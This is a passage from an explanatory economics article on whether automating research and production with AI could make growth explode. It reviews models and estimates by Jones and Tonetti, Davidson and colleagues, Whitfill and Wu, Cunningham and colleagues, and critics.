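Aghion and colleagues examined this loop alongside their model of automated production. In the simplest version, people make all the goods, and output equals technology times labour, A × L. Some of the output becomes machines, which are used only in research. Research consists of many tasks, such as ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and analysing data. The tasks are gross complements, and machines can do some of them.

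Suppose the task elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over half of the research tasks in a single step. If machines are plentiful, researchers can concentrate on the remaining half, and research effort rises fourfold, for the same reason that output did in the model of production. In the research equation of the 1990s, the effect on technology depends on λ, which describes how much progress responds to extra research effort, and β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology ends up 59% better than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to the old level. With β = 0 instead, technology grows four times as fast for ever, but at a constant rate.

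If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, the same number of researchers gets more done each year. At this task elasticity, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year adds 2 percentage points to the growth of effective research labour. With a population that grows by 1% a year and β = 3, the formula that Aghion and colleagues derive gives

growth of technology = (2% + 1%)/3 = 1% a year,

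compared with 0.33% without automation. But the formula holds only if machines multiply faster than effective research labour. Aghion and colleagues note that this is true for many parameter values, for instance whenever β is below one. It is not true in this example, where effective research labour grows by 3% a year and the stock of machines by only 2%. Machines therefore become the scarce input, and growth settles at 0.5%.

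The largest change comes when machines take over the last research task. With λ = 1, technology's growth rate is then proportional to K/A^β, where K is the number of machines. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate of K is proportional to A/K. The product of the two growth rates is therefore proportional to A^(1−β), which rises without limit if β is below one. Aghion and colleagues show that technology eventually grows faster than the stock of machines, so its growth rate is at least the square root of this product. That is enough for a Type II explosion, even though people still make all the goods.

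When the task elasticity is one, growth can explode even with partial automation. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. Growth then explodes if a 1% improvement in technology directly raises output by more than 0.5%. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the original proof as wrong and credits Trammell with a correct one, so the result still holds.

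### The condition for an explosion

Trammell and Korinek put these cases into a common form. If machines do all the research but people remain essential in production, the research input grows with output. The condition for explosive growth is then the same as in the lab equipment models, where output pays for research. With a constant population, growth explodes if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

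The best-known estimate of λ/β, about 1/3 (for example, λ = 1 and β = 3), comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. At that value, automating research alone does not make growth explode, and without population growth it could not keep growth constant. With a growing population, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

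The transition could be much more dramatic than this. If machines suddenly multiplied research effort by ten in an economy where technology was growing by 2% a year, that growth rate would jump to 20%. If research effort then stayed constant, growth would fall to 2.9% after ten years and 1.5% after twenty. After those twenty years, technology would be 2.35 times as good as at the start, compared with 1.3 times without the machines.

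Research effort might also keep rising for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The capacity of the chips in use had been doubling about every ten months. If research effort grew at that pace, technology growth would tend towards about 28% a year, even with λ = 1 and β = 3.

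In the United States, spending on information-processing equipment is about 1.7% of GDP, so it could rise about 58-fold before it took up the whole economy. At constant chip prices, that is fewer than six doublings, which would take under five years. Better chips would prolong the surge. Trammell and Korinek add that even a temporary surge could have a permanent effect, because it would bring forward the invention of machines that can also do all the work of production.

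### When machines also help to make goods

The feedback is stronger if machines matter in production too. Suppose that output is proportional to A × K^α and that the research input is K^ξ, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the exponent on capital in research. If the capital stock is proportional to output, then K is proportional to A × K^α, and solving for K gives A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

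growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β),

so growth explodes if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β.

If machines do all the research (ξ = 1), with λ = 1 and β = 3, α must exceed two thirds. Capital's share of income, which equals α in this model, is currently a little over one third. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 for explosive growth comes from nearly the same calculation. If machines had a weight of one half in research, α would have to exceed 0.83.

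A fixed natural resource does little to prevent an explosion in this model. If land receives 5% of income and machines do everything else, α is 0.95, and an exponent on capital in research of just over 0.15 is enough for an explosion. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share of income rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows. But with fully automated research, the slowdown begins only when land's share passes one third. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect that automating both sectors in the near future would make growth accelerate for a substantial period, even if resources later ended the acceleration.

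An economy that meets the condition may still take a long time to explode. Suppose technology initially improves by 1% a year, β is 3 and machines do all the research. If the capital stock kept pace with output, the explosion would come after 300 years with α at 0.7 and 50 years with α at 0.8. The actual waits would be longer, because the capital stock falls behind output when growth accelerates.

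### Chips, software and copied researchers

The estimate of 1/3 describes human researchers across many industries, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the figure might be higher for automated research. One is that machines can be copied. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) argue that as a larger share of the population went into research, the average researcher became less able. Counting researchers therefore overstates how much research effort grew and understates its productivity. They estimate that λ/β would be about 3/5 if average ability had stayed the same, as it could if a laboratory ran many copies of its best AI model.

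Some industries have also had much higher returns than average. The efficiency of semiconductors doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of people improving them grew only about one fifth as fast. If other industries contributed nothing to this progress, λ/β for chips is about 5. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year in many areas. The number of AI researchers grew somewhat more slowly, which implies a λ/β above one.

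The next table shows what each estimate would imply if it applied to all automated research and population grew by 1% a year.

| Basis of the estimate | λ/β | Long-run growth of technology if only research is automated | α above which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy as a whole | 1/3 | 0.5% | 0.67 |
| Adjusted for researchers' ability | 3/5 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| AI software | above 1 | explosive | none needed |
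| Semiconductors | about 5 | explosive | none needed |

The last two rows are the least certain, because the estimates assume that researchers produced all the progress in their field. AI researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If that explains part of the progress, λ/β for software could be below one.

Machines might also work in ways that people cannot. Human researchers exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing. A laboratory could instead use extra computing power to build one larger system, which might raise λ. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2019), discoveries come from combining existing ideas, and people find it increasingly hard to keep enough of them in mind. A machine that could consider larger combinations would face a lower β.

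Automating research may speed up growth less if useful research needs information that only economic activity produces, such as records of how people do their jobs or how products fail. Even a huge number of excellent virtual researchers would then have to wait for the economy to generate more of it. Trammell and Korinek point out that much of the recent progress in AI came from learning to use the huge amount of data already on the internet. Further progress may depend on new data that grow only as fast as output.

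### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some research cannot be sped up by adding researchers, because they need the result of one experiment to design the next. Suppose that technology can improve by at most 5% a year, however many researchers work on it. Automating research could then raise growth from 2% to nearly 5%, but no further. If better technology shortened the experiments, this limit would rise over time. Trammell and Korinek say economists can only speculate about how fast it would rise.

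The estimate by Bloom and his co-authors doesn't settle this question, because it gives only the ratio of λ to β. A ratio of 1/3 fits λ = 1 and β = 3, but it also fits λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. With either pair, a tenfold increase in research effort eventually makes technology 2.15 times as good as it would have been. But in an economy growing by 2% a year, the increase would immediately raise growth to 20% with the first pair and to only 2.5% with the second. The long-run condition for an explosion is the same in both cases, but in the second, automating research would barely change growth for years.

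Lower profits could also limit research, whether people or machines do it, because faster innovation shortens the time each invention earns money.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

Better chips allow AI researchers to do more work, and better AI can help to design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network in which research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. They had presented an early version in April 2025 as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

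The model contains two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector aids research in another, as with software and chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which can then fund more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Whether growth accelerates can depend on a single sector, such as software. In a simplified example, machines do all software research, and a 1% increase in effective AI researchers eventually makes software 0.9% more efficient. The same chips can then run 0.9% more researchers, who improve software by another 0.81%, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the process fades.

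Suppose that machines also do 5% of the tasks in chip research. With λ/β at 5 for chips and a task elasticity of one, 1% more AI researchers eventually make chips 0.05 × 5 = 0.25% better. With software and chips combined, a 1% increase in AI researchers then leads to a further increase of 1.15%, so growth accelerates. The feedback would be stronger if the extra output also paid for more chips.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, machines did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model produced a singularity within six years. This result assumes that degree of automation, so it does not predict a singularity six years from now.

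Such a short time is possible partly because AI already improves so fast. If a technology's growth rate rises by 0.25% for each 1% improvement in its level, a technology that initially doubles every year becomes infinite after 5.8 years, while one that initially grows at 2% a year takes 200 years. The explosion therefore comes much earlier in a model calibrated to AI software than in one calibrated to the whole economy, even if the feedback is equally strong in both.

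*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an essay from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, divides the feedback into three loops. Using qualitative arguments, it puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. It puts the chance higher still if all three operate together. The chip production loop may be the slowest, however, because building chip factories takes much longer than changing software.

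### When some research still needs people

The software and chips example assumed a task elasticity of one. If research tasks are instead gross complements, the ones that only people can do may hold back the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones for the point that extra computing power loses value in research if it grows much faster than the number of human researchers.

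This effect can be strong in the model of production with a task elasticity of 0.5. Suppose machines can do 90% of research tasks. With 81 AI researchers for each human one, research effort is 50 times what the people could achieve alone. With 810, it is 91 times, and no number of AI researchers can raise it above 100 times. With λ/β at 1/3, even a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology only 4.6 times as good as it would otherwise have been.

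Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the share of research that needs people will level off at some minimum or keep shrinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers one way to define "fast enough" more precisely. In its model, each 1% improvement in AI technology raises the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The first effect makes AI researchers more numerous or faster, and the second lets them do tasks they couldn't do before.

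Suppose the task elasticity is 0.5, η is 1 and μ is 0.2. Each 1% improvement then raises the AI contribution to research by 1%, but raises the effective contribution of people by only 0.4%, because they concentrate on slightly fewer tasks. The slower-growing contribution determines the long-run pace of research. With λ = 1, research can accelerate only if β is below 0.4, whereas any β below one would allow it without the human bottleneck. If μ were 0.5 or more, people would no longer be the bottleneck. Running more copies of a system that cannot do the remaining tasks is therefore a poor substitute for making it able to do them.

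### Can more thinking replace more computing?

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If AI replaced every human researcher, there might be plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. This shortage would not matter much if good ideas could make up for it, for example by improving the design of experiments or making it possible to learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Once AI can replace human researchers, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, whether human or artificial.

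| Elasticity between computing power and research labour | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|
| Below one | β is below zero |
| Equal to one | λ × the exponent on research labour is greater than β |
| Above one | λ is greater than β |

The first condition requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they think an elasticity below one practically rules out a software-only explosion.

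To estimate the elasticity, they collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They asked how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. In their first version, the elasticity is 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

But researchers may learn little about a much larger model from an experiment that was informative about a small one in 2016. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company can afford. Computing became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra ideas are useless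 without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, and some of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always one third of that used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a lab has enough computing power to run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

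Even a low elasticity would not have the same effect as a permanent shortage of people, because firms can build more chips. If computing power limited research, the feedback could still run through the economy, because better technology would raise output and the extra output would pay for more chips. Growth might then accelerate as fast as firms can build chip factories and power plants. But in the version with large experiments, more chips would help only if companies did not use them all to train correspondingly larger models, since each experiment would then need more computing power too.

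### How strong the feedback is now

In their paper, Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, try to measure whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. In a post for METR (2026), a group that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the nine explain that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow even faster than in the past five years.

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. Automating all AI research would not necessarily produce one, they argue, because progress could still fade if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough or if some other input ran short. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design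 even better machines and so would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

In the basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities. If 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% higher capabilities speed up the search by 0.8%, the strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself only if the strength is greater than β, so if β is 0.6, for example, a strength of 0.4 is too low.

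To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4-fold, compared with fourfold at 15%.

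On this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but feedback below the threshold still speeds it up. In the basic model, a loop with about three fifths of the required strength eventually makes progress roughly two and a half times as fast as growth in outside inputs alone would. A gain of 12% per point would make it about five times as fast. So AI could improve much faster than before without accelerating by itself, as long as companies kept adding researchers and chips.

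Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. An engineer who writes code twice as fast does not necessarily do research twice as fast, since experiments may take as long as before. But they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI companies' own accounts show that the loop exists, but give less evidence of how strong it is. Davidson and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2025 report by Google DeepMind that its AlphaEvolve system had found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

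Past progress in algorithms is also hard to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But companies rapidly added computing power throughout those years, and progress in algorithms has historically depended on it. If shortages of electricity or money slowed the growth of computing power, algorithms might improve more slowly too. Acceleration could also be brief, because the strength of the loop would change as some inputs became scarce.

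Faster progress in AI research would also not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. A system could become extremely good at improving its own training while gaining little skill at running a hospital or repairing a power line. In Davidson and colleagues' model, such a system would strengthen the technological loop but add little to the economic one.

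Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last figure would help show whether AI is taking over the tasks that limit research or only speeding up tasks that were already easy.

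## 2025 and 2026: how long the remaining human tasks hold growth back

Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace of automation in their simulations because economists knew too little about the actual pace. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then simulated how growth would respond if AI continued this process or sped it up. Their paper is still preliminary, and some of its figures changed considerably between the January and March 2026 versions.

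### What machines have contributed since 1950

In their model, as in earlier task models, either people or machines can do a task, and firms automate it once machines become cheaper. Switching adds nothing to productivity at that moment. If a clerk and a machine can each check a batch of invoices for $100, replacing the clerk saves nothing. But if the machine's cost falls by 5% a year and the clerk's stays the same, the firm pays only about $60 for the same work ten years later. Automation raises productivity over time because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

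Jones and Tonetti express this as

productivity growth = improvement of people + other improvements + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

Productivity here means total factor productivity. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35% of income on average.

To separate the terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle perform. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. Its estimates imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

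As in the earlier task model, automation augments labour. Jones and Tonetti assume a task elasticity of 0.3, so automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year raises labour-augmenting technology by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. The measured increase was 2.3%, which leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements combined. Better machines therefore have to account for all the growth, which requires them to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

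The figure is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, machines easily do long calculations that would take people many hours, but have difficulty crossing a cluttered room, which people do without effort.

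Measured by the usual method, capital-augmenting technology in the same private business data fell by 1% a year for seventy years, as if machines had been getting worse. The task model helps to explain this fall, which automation can produce by spreading the same machines over more tasks.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. Because tasks are gross complements, better machines on a fixed set of tasks earn a shrinking share of income. By 2023 capital's share would have been close to zero instead of 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

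The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly, although they would have had less reason to do so.

The next table shows how the results change with the assumptions. Each cell gives the minimum by which machines improved faster than people, in percentage points a year, followed by the minimum share of productivity growth that would have disappeared if automation had stopped. The stopping date is 1950 for private business and agriculture and 1987 for the other industries.

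| | Task elasticity 0.1 | Task elasticity 0.3 | Task elasticity 0.5 | Task elasticity 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2.2; 57% | 3.6; 87% | 6.2; 134% | 0.1; not given |
| Agriculture | 2.3; 22% | 3.2; 28% | 4.9; 39% | 0.7; not given |
| Computers | 6.9; 14% | 9.5; 20% | 14.1; 30% | 2.0; not given |
| Motor vehicles | 4.5; 48% | 5.5; 57% | 7.2; 74% | 1.4; not given |
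| Retail trade | 6.5; 37% | 8.5; 50% | 12.1; 73% | 2.2; not given |
| Software | 1.9; 25% | 3.8; 50% | 7.3; 95% | −1.0; not given |

A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

The results are fairly robust to changes in the task elasticity, but not to changes in the pace of automation. If firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti do not report the lost growth for this case. With a gap of 0.1 points and a capital share of at most 42%, the loss they could demonstrate would be about 0.04 points a year, out of growth of 1.2%. The true loss could be larger, since the 0.1-point gap is a minimum.

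The finding that automation produced most of past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each task machines did in years such as 1957. No official statistics record this. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show whether the estimates are consistent, though consistent estimates could still be wrong.

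The two economists estimated in January that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. But *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### How easily one task replaces another

Jones and Tonetti chose a task elasticity of 0.3 partly because of the evidence on substitution between capital and labour. The task elasticity should be lower than the capital-labour elasticity, which also reflects firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Gechert and his colleagues' estimate of 0.3 for capital and labour would put the task elasticity at 0.3 or less, while Oberfield and Raval's range would allow values up to 0.7.

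Computers' share of income is more direct evidence. If tasks were gross substitutes, the enormous fall in the price of computing should have raised this share. In US private business it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are used almost everywhere.

The falling share for computers fits a task elasticity below one, but it does not show how far below. The figures cover equipment, and some of the spending may have moved to software, which Nordhaus found to be the main source of growth in information capital. AI's share could still rise for many years if AI took over human tasks fast enough.

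### The gain from unlimited work in some tasks

Jones and Tonetti give a formula for how much richer the economy would become if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. The gain depends on the share of income those tasks currently earn, s, and the task elasticity, ε.

In the CES function, output depends on a sum with one term for each task:

Y^(−(1−ε)/ε) = sum of [weight × (amount of the task)^(−(1−ε)/ε)].

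Under perfect competition, each term's fraction of the sum equals the task's share of income. When ε is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task's term falls to zero as the amount of the task becomes infinite. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its original size. Solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

At an elasticity of 0.5 the last exponent equals one, and the formula works like the driver's average speed in the earlier example. If a stage that took 2% of the driving time now takes none, the average speed rises by about 2%.

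| Tasks that machines do without limit | Task elasticity 0.2 | Task elasticity 0.3 | Task elasticity 0.5 | Task elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of income) | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Cognitive work (half of income) | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |

Free and unlimited software would therefore make the economy only about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti, who round down, put the gain from unlimited cognitive work at 18% with an elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.75 the same change more than triples output, and at one the gain is infinite. So economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about its effect on output.

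Jones's published essay seems to use a lower elasticity. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that ran the essay, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19% if such work made up half of all inputs. The formula gives a gain of 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 and 35% at 0.3.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out what the replaced workers do next. Suppose that cognitive workers, other workers and capital each receive a third of income, and that the task elasticity is 0.3. If the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people doing those tasks would double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the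 gain may be closer to 19% at first. It would grow as people changed jobs and firms invested some of the extra output in machines.

### Two simulations

These calculations describe a single change. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let automation and research reinforce each other. Output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better at each task. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The research equation uses the familiar exponents λ = 1 and β = 3. In the model, population grows by 1% a year and people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

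In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines initially improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year in 2020, when the simulation starts, to only 2.5% in 2075. By 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite around 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. But simulated growth is already 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so 2060 is better read as about forty years after all machines begin to improve like computers, whenever that happens.

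The figures keep changing. In January, people in the first simulation were 19% richer by 2060. Slides for Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put the gain at 15% and show growth in the second simulation reaching 13% by 2040. In every version, though, AI that only continues the historical pattern brings little extra income for several decades.

### Why the two simulations differ

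The long-run difference comes from the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti measure this strength with Φ (phi), which is how much further output eventually rises after an initial increase of 1%.

In the first simulation, 1% more output pays for 1% more research, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas, since λ/β is 1/3. A 1% larger stock of ideas makes people 0.5% better and machines 4.13% better at each task. Machines count in proportion to the ratio of capital's income to labour's, which settles at about 0.57 when people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Output per person therefore rises by

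0.5% + 0.57 × 4.13% = 2.85%

for each 1% of new ideas. A third of this is 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95. Each round of feedback is slightly weaker than the last, and growth does not explode. Its long-run rate is

Φ × population growth/(1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1%/0.05 = 19% a year.

In the second simulation, 1% more ideas make machines 9.96% better, and the same calculation gives a Φ of 2.06. Each round is about twice as strong as the last, so output becomes infinite at a finite date.

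A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to settle whether growth will explode in the very long run. Growth would rise to 9% a year if Φ were 0.9, but it would explode, even without population growth, if Φ were above one. In the January version, the historical pattern implied a Φ above one, so two months of revisions changed the prediction from an eventual explosion to a rise to a high constant rate.

Φ also depends on the task elasticity. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for it:

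Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − ε))/growth of total output.

On the historical pattern this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about one. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would be 1.3.

For the next few decades, the speed of the feedback matters more than whether Φ is just below or just above one. Even strong feedback can take a long time to produce explosive growth. If a single equation described the second simulation, which starts with growth of 4.2% and has a Φ of 2.06, output would become infinite after 1/(1.06 × 4.2%), or about 22 years. In the full model this takes about 40 years, because the tasks people still do hold output back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

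### What happens to the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the estimated share of tasks that machines did between 1950 and 2023. These data do not show whether machines will be able to do the last few tasks, so Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions.

| Assumption about the last tasks | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Growth explodes, but not in the next 75 years | Output becomes infinite by about 2060 |
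| People's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Output becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| People always do 3% of the tasks | Growth rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls to 0.5% a year |

If machines eventually take over every task, a low task elasticity delays the explosion but cannot prevent it, because no human task is left to limit output. If people's share of tasks shrinks without reaching zero, the elasticity also affects whether growth explodes or settles at a high rate. In these simulations, growth comes back down only if some tasks remain human permanently. It then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, as in Baumol's argument.

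Even if some tasks always required people, output could first grow a great deal. Machines already did an estimated 81% of tasks in 2023. If they took over all but 3% of tasks and their work became practically unlimited, workers would concentrate on less than a sixth of the tasks they do now. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output per person would rise about 18-fold, not counting any improvement in people themselves. At 2% growth a year, that increase would take more than 140 years. If it took 40 years, growth would average about 7% a year.

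If the historical pattern continues, the three assumptions lead to nearly identical growth for the next 75 years, so growth figures from those years could not show which assumption is right. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class.

### Where the simulations may be too slow

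Other simulations give very different results. Davidson and colleagues got a singularity within six years when machines did all software research and a small part of other research. Jones and Tonetti also list GATE, a tool the research group Epoch AI released in 2025 for exploring automation scenarios, among the works that point to possible explosive growth. They say these works show theoretical possibilities, whereas their own uses industry data to measure automation and its effects.

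But historical data can be a poor guide if AI differs from earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the paper a very reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon. Coey responds to the January version, but most of the post's objections also apply to the later one.

One objection is that the simulations overstate the delay because they assume a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks in the same proportion. In practice, inventors should concentrate on the tasks that limit output, since these are the most valuable to automate. However, inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the historical automation rate already reflects their response. The objection is strongest if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at a chosen task.

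Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out AI that improves AI. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, better software for AI research helps to produce still better software. With a single stock, ideas can increase research only by first raising output across the whole economy. The human tasks that slow down production therefore slow down research just as much, although a software laboratory may depend on very different tasks from a hospital or a building site.

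Coey also questions whether the research equation will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would lower β, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Φ is proportional to λ/β, so halving β from 3 to 1.5 would raise Φ on the historical pattern from 0.95 to 1.9. By the single-equation calculation, an economy that started with 2% growth would then reach infinite output after about 55 years. Lowering β only to 2.8 would push Φ just above one, but output would not become infinite for thousands of years.

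Coey also proposes adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a new kind of labour that firms could increase by investing. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in an automated task, so adding digital workers would change little by itself. It would matter if they could do the tasks that other machines cannot, and if one system could learn many such tasks at about the same time.

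People may also do the hardest tasks together with AI. Jones and Tonetti treat a task as done either by people or by machines, so in their model better computers do not make people better at human tasks. If AI tools made nurses or teachers 3% more productive every year, growth with permanently human tasks would fall to 3% rather than 0.5%. Coey has no finished alternative model and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

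### A disagreement about dates

The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that Jones and Tonetti's historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, miss a break in the trend. Earlier machines mostly did one kind of task each. AI systems can now transfer what they learn between tasks, but this has not yet had much effect on the economy. The author expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of the decade, and he expects economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would give similar results with his assumptions about automation.

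His evidence is benchmarks on which AI quickly matches or overtakes people at cognitive tasks, including METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He claims that the pattern extends to physical work, and regards the remaining problems with robots as mostly ordinary engineering. The extension to physical work is the least certain step, because most of the benchmarks do not involve robots, and laboratory demonstrations do not show what it would cost to build and maintain enough robots for a whole economy.

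According to the post, the task elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true of the limit set by human labour, but the author expects other limits after 2030, such as energy. If energy supply grew slowly, the elasticity would still determine how much that held back the rest of the economy.

Robots would also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. In the AK model, with saving of 20% and depreciation of 5%, the economy grows 30% a year only if each machine produces 1.75 times its own value every year. At the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital and workers together produce only 0.4 times the value of the capital.

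Even so, the post disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when machines will do the remaining tasks, not about how those tasks limit growth. Evidence about robots in the next few years should therefore help to settle the disagreement.

### What Jones and other economists expect

Jones thinks that growth could explode rather than stay at 2%, but that this would happen slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that growth can accelerate substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He notes in the slides that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars first succeeded, in the 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

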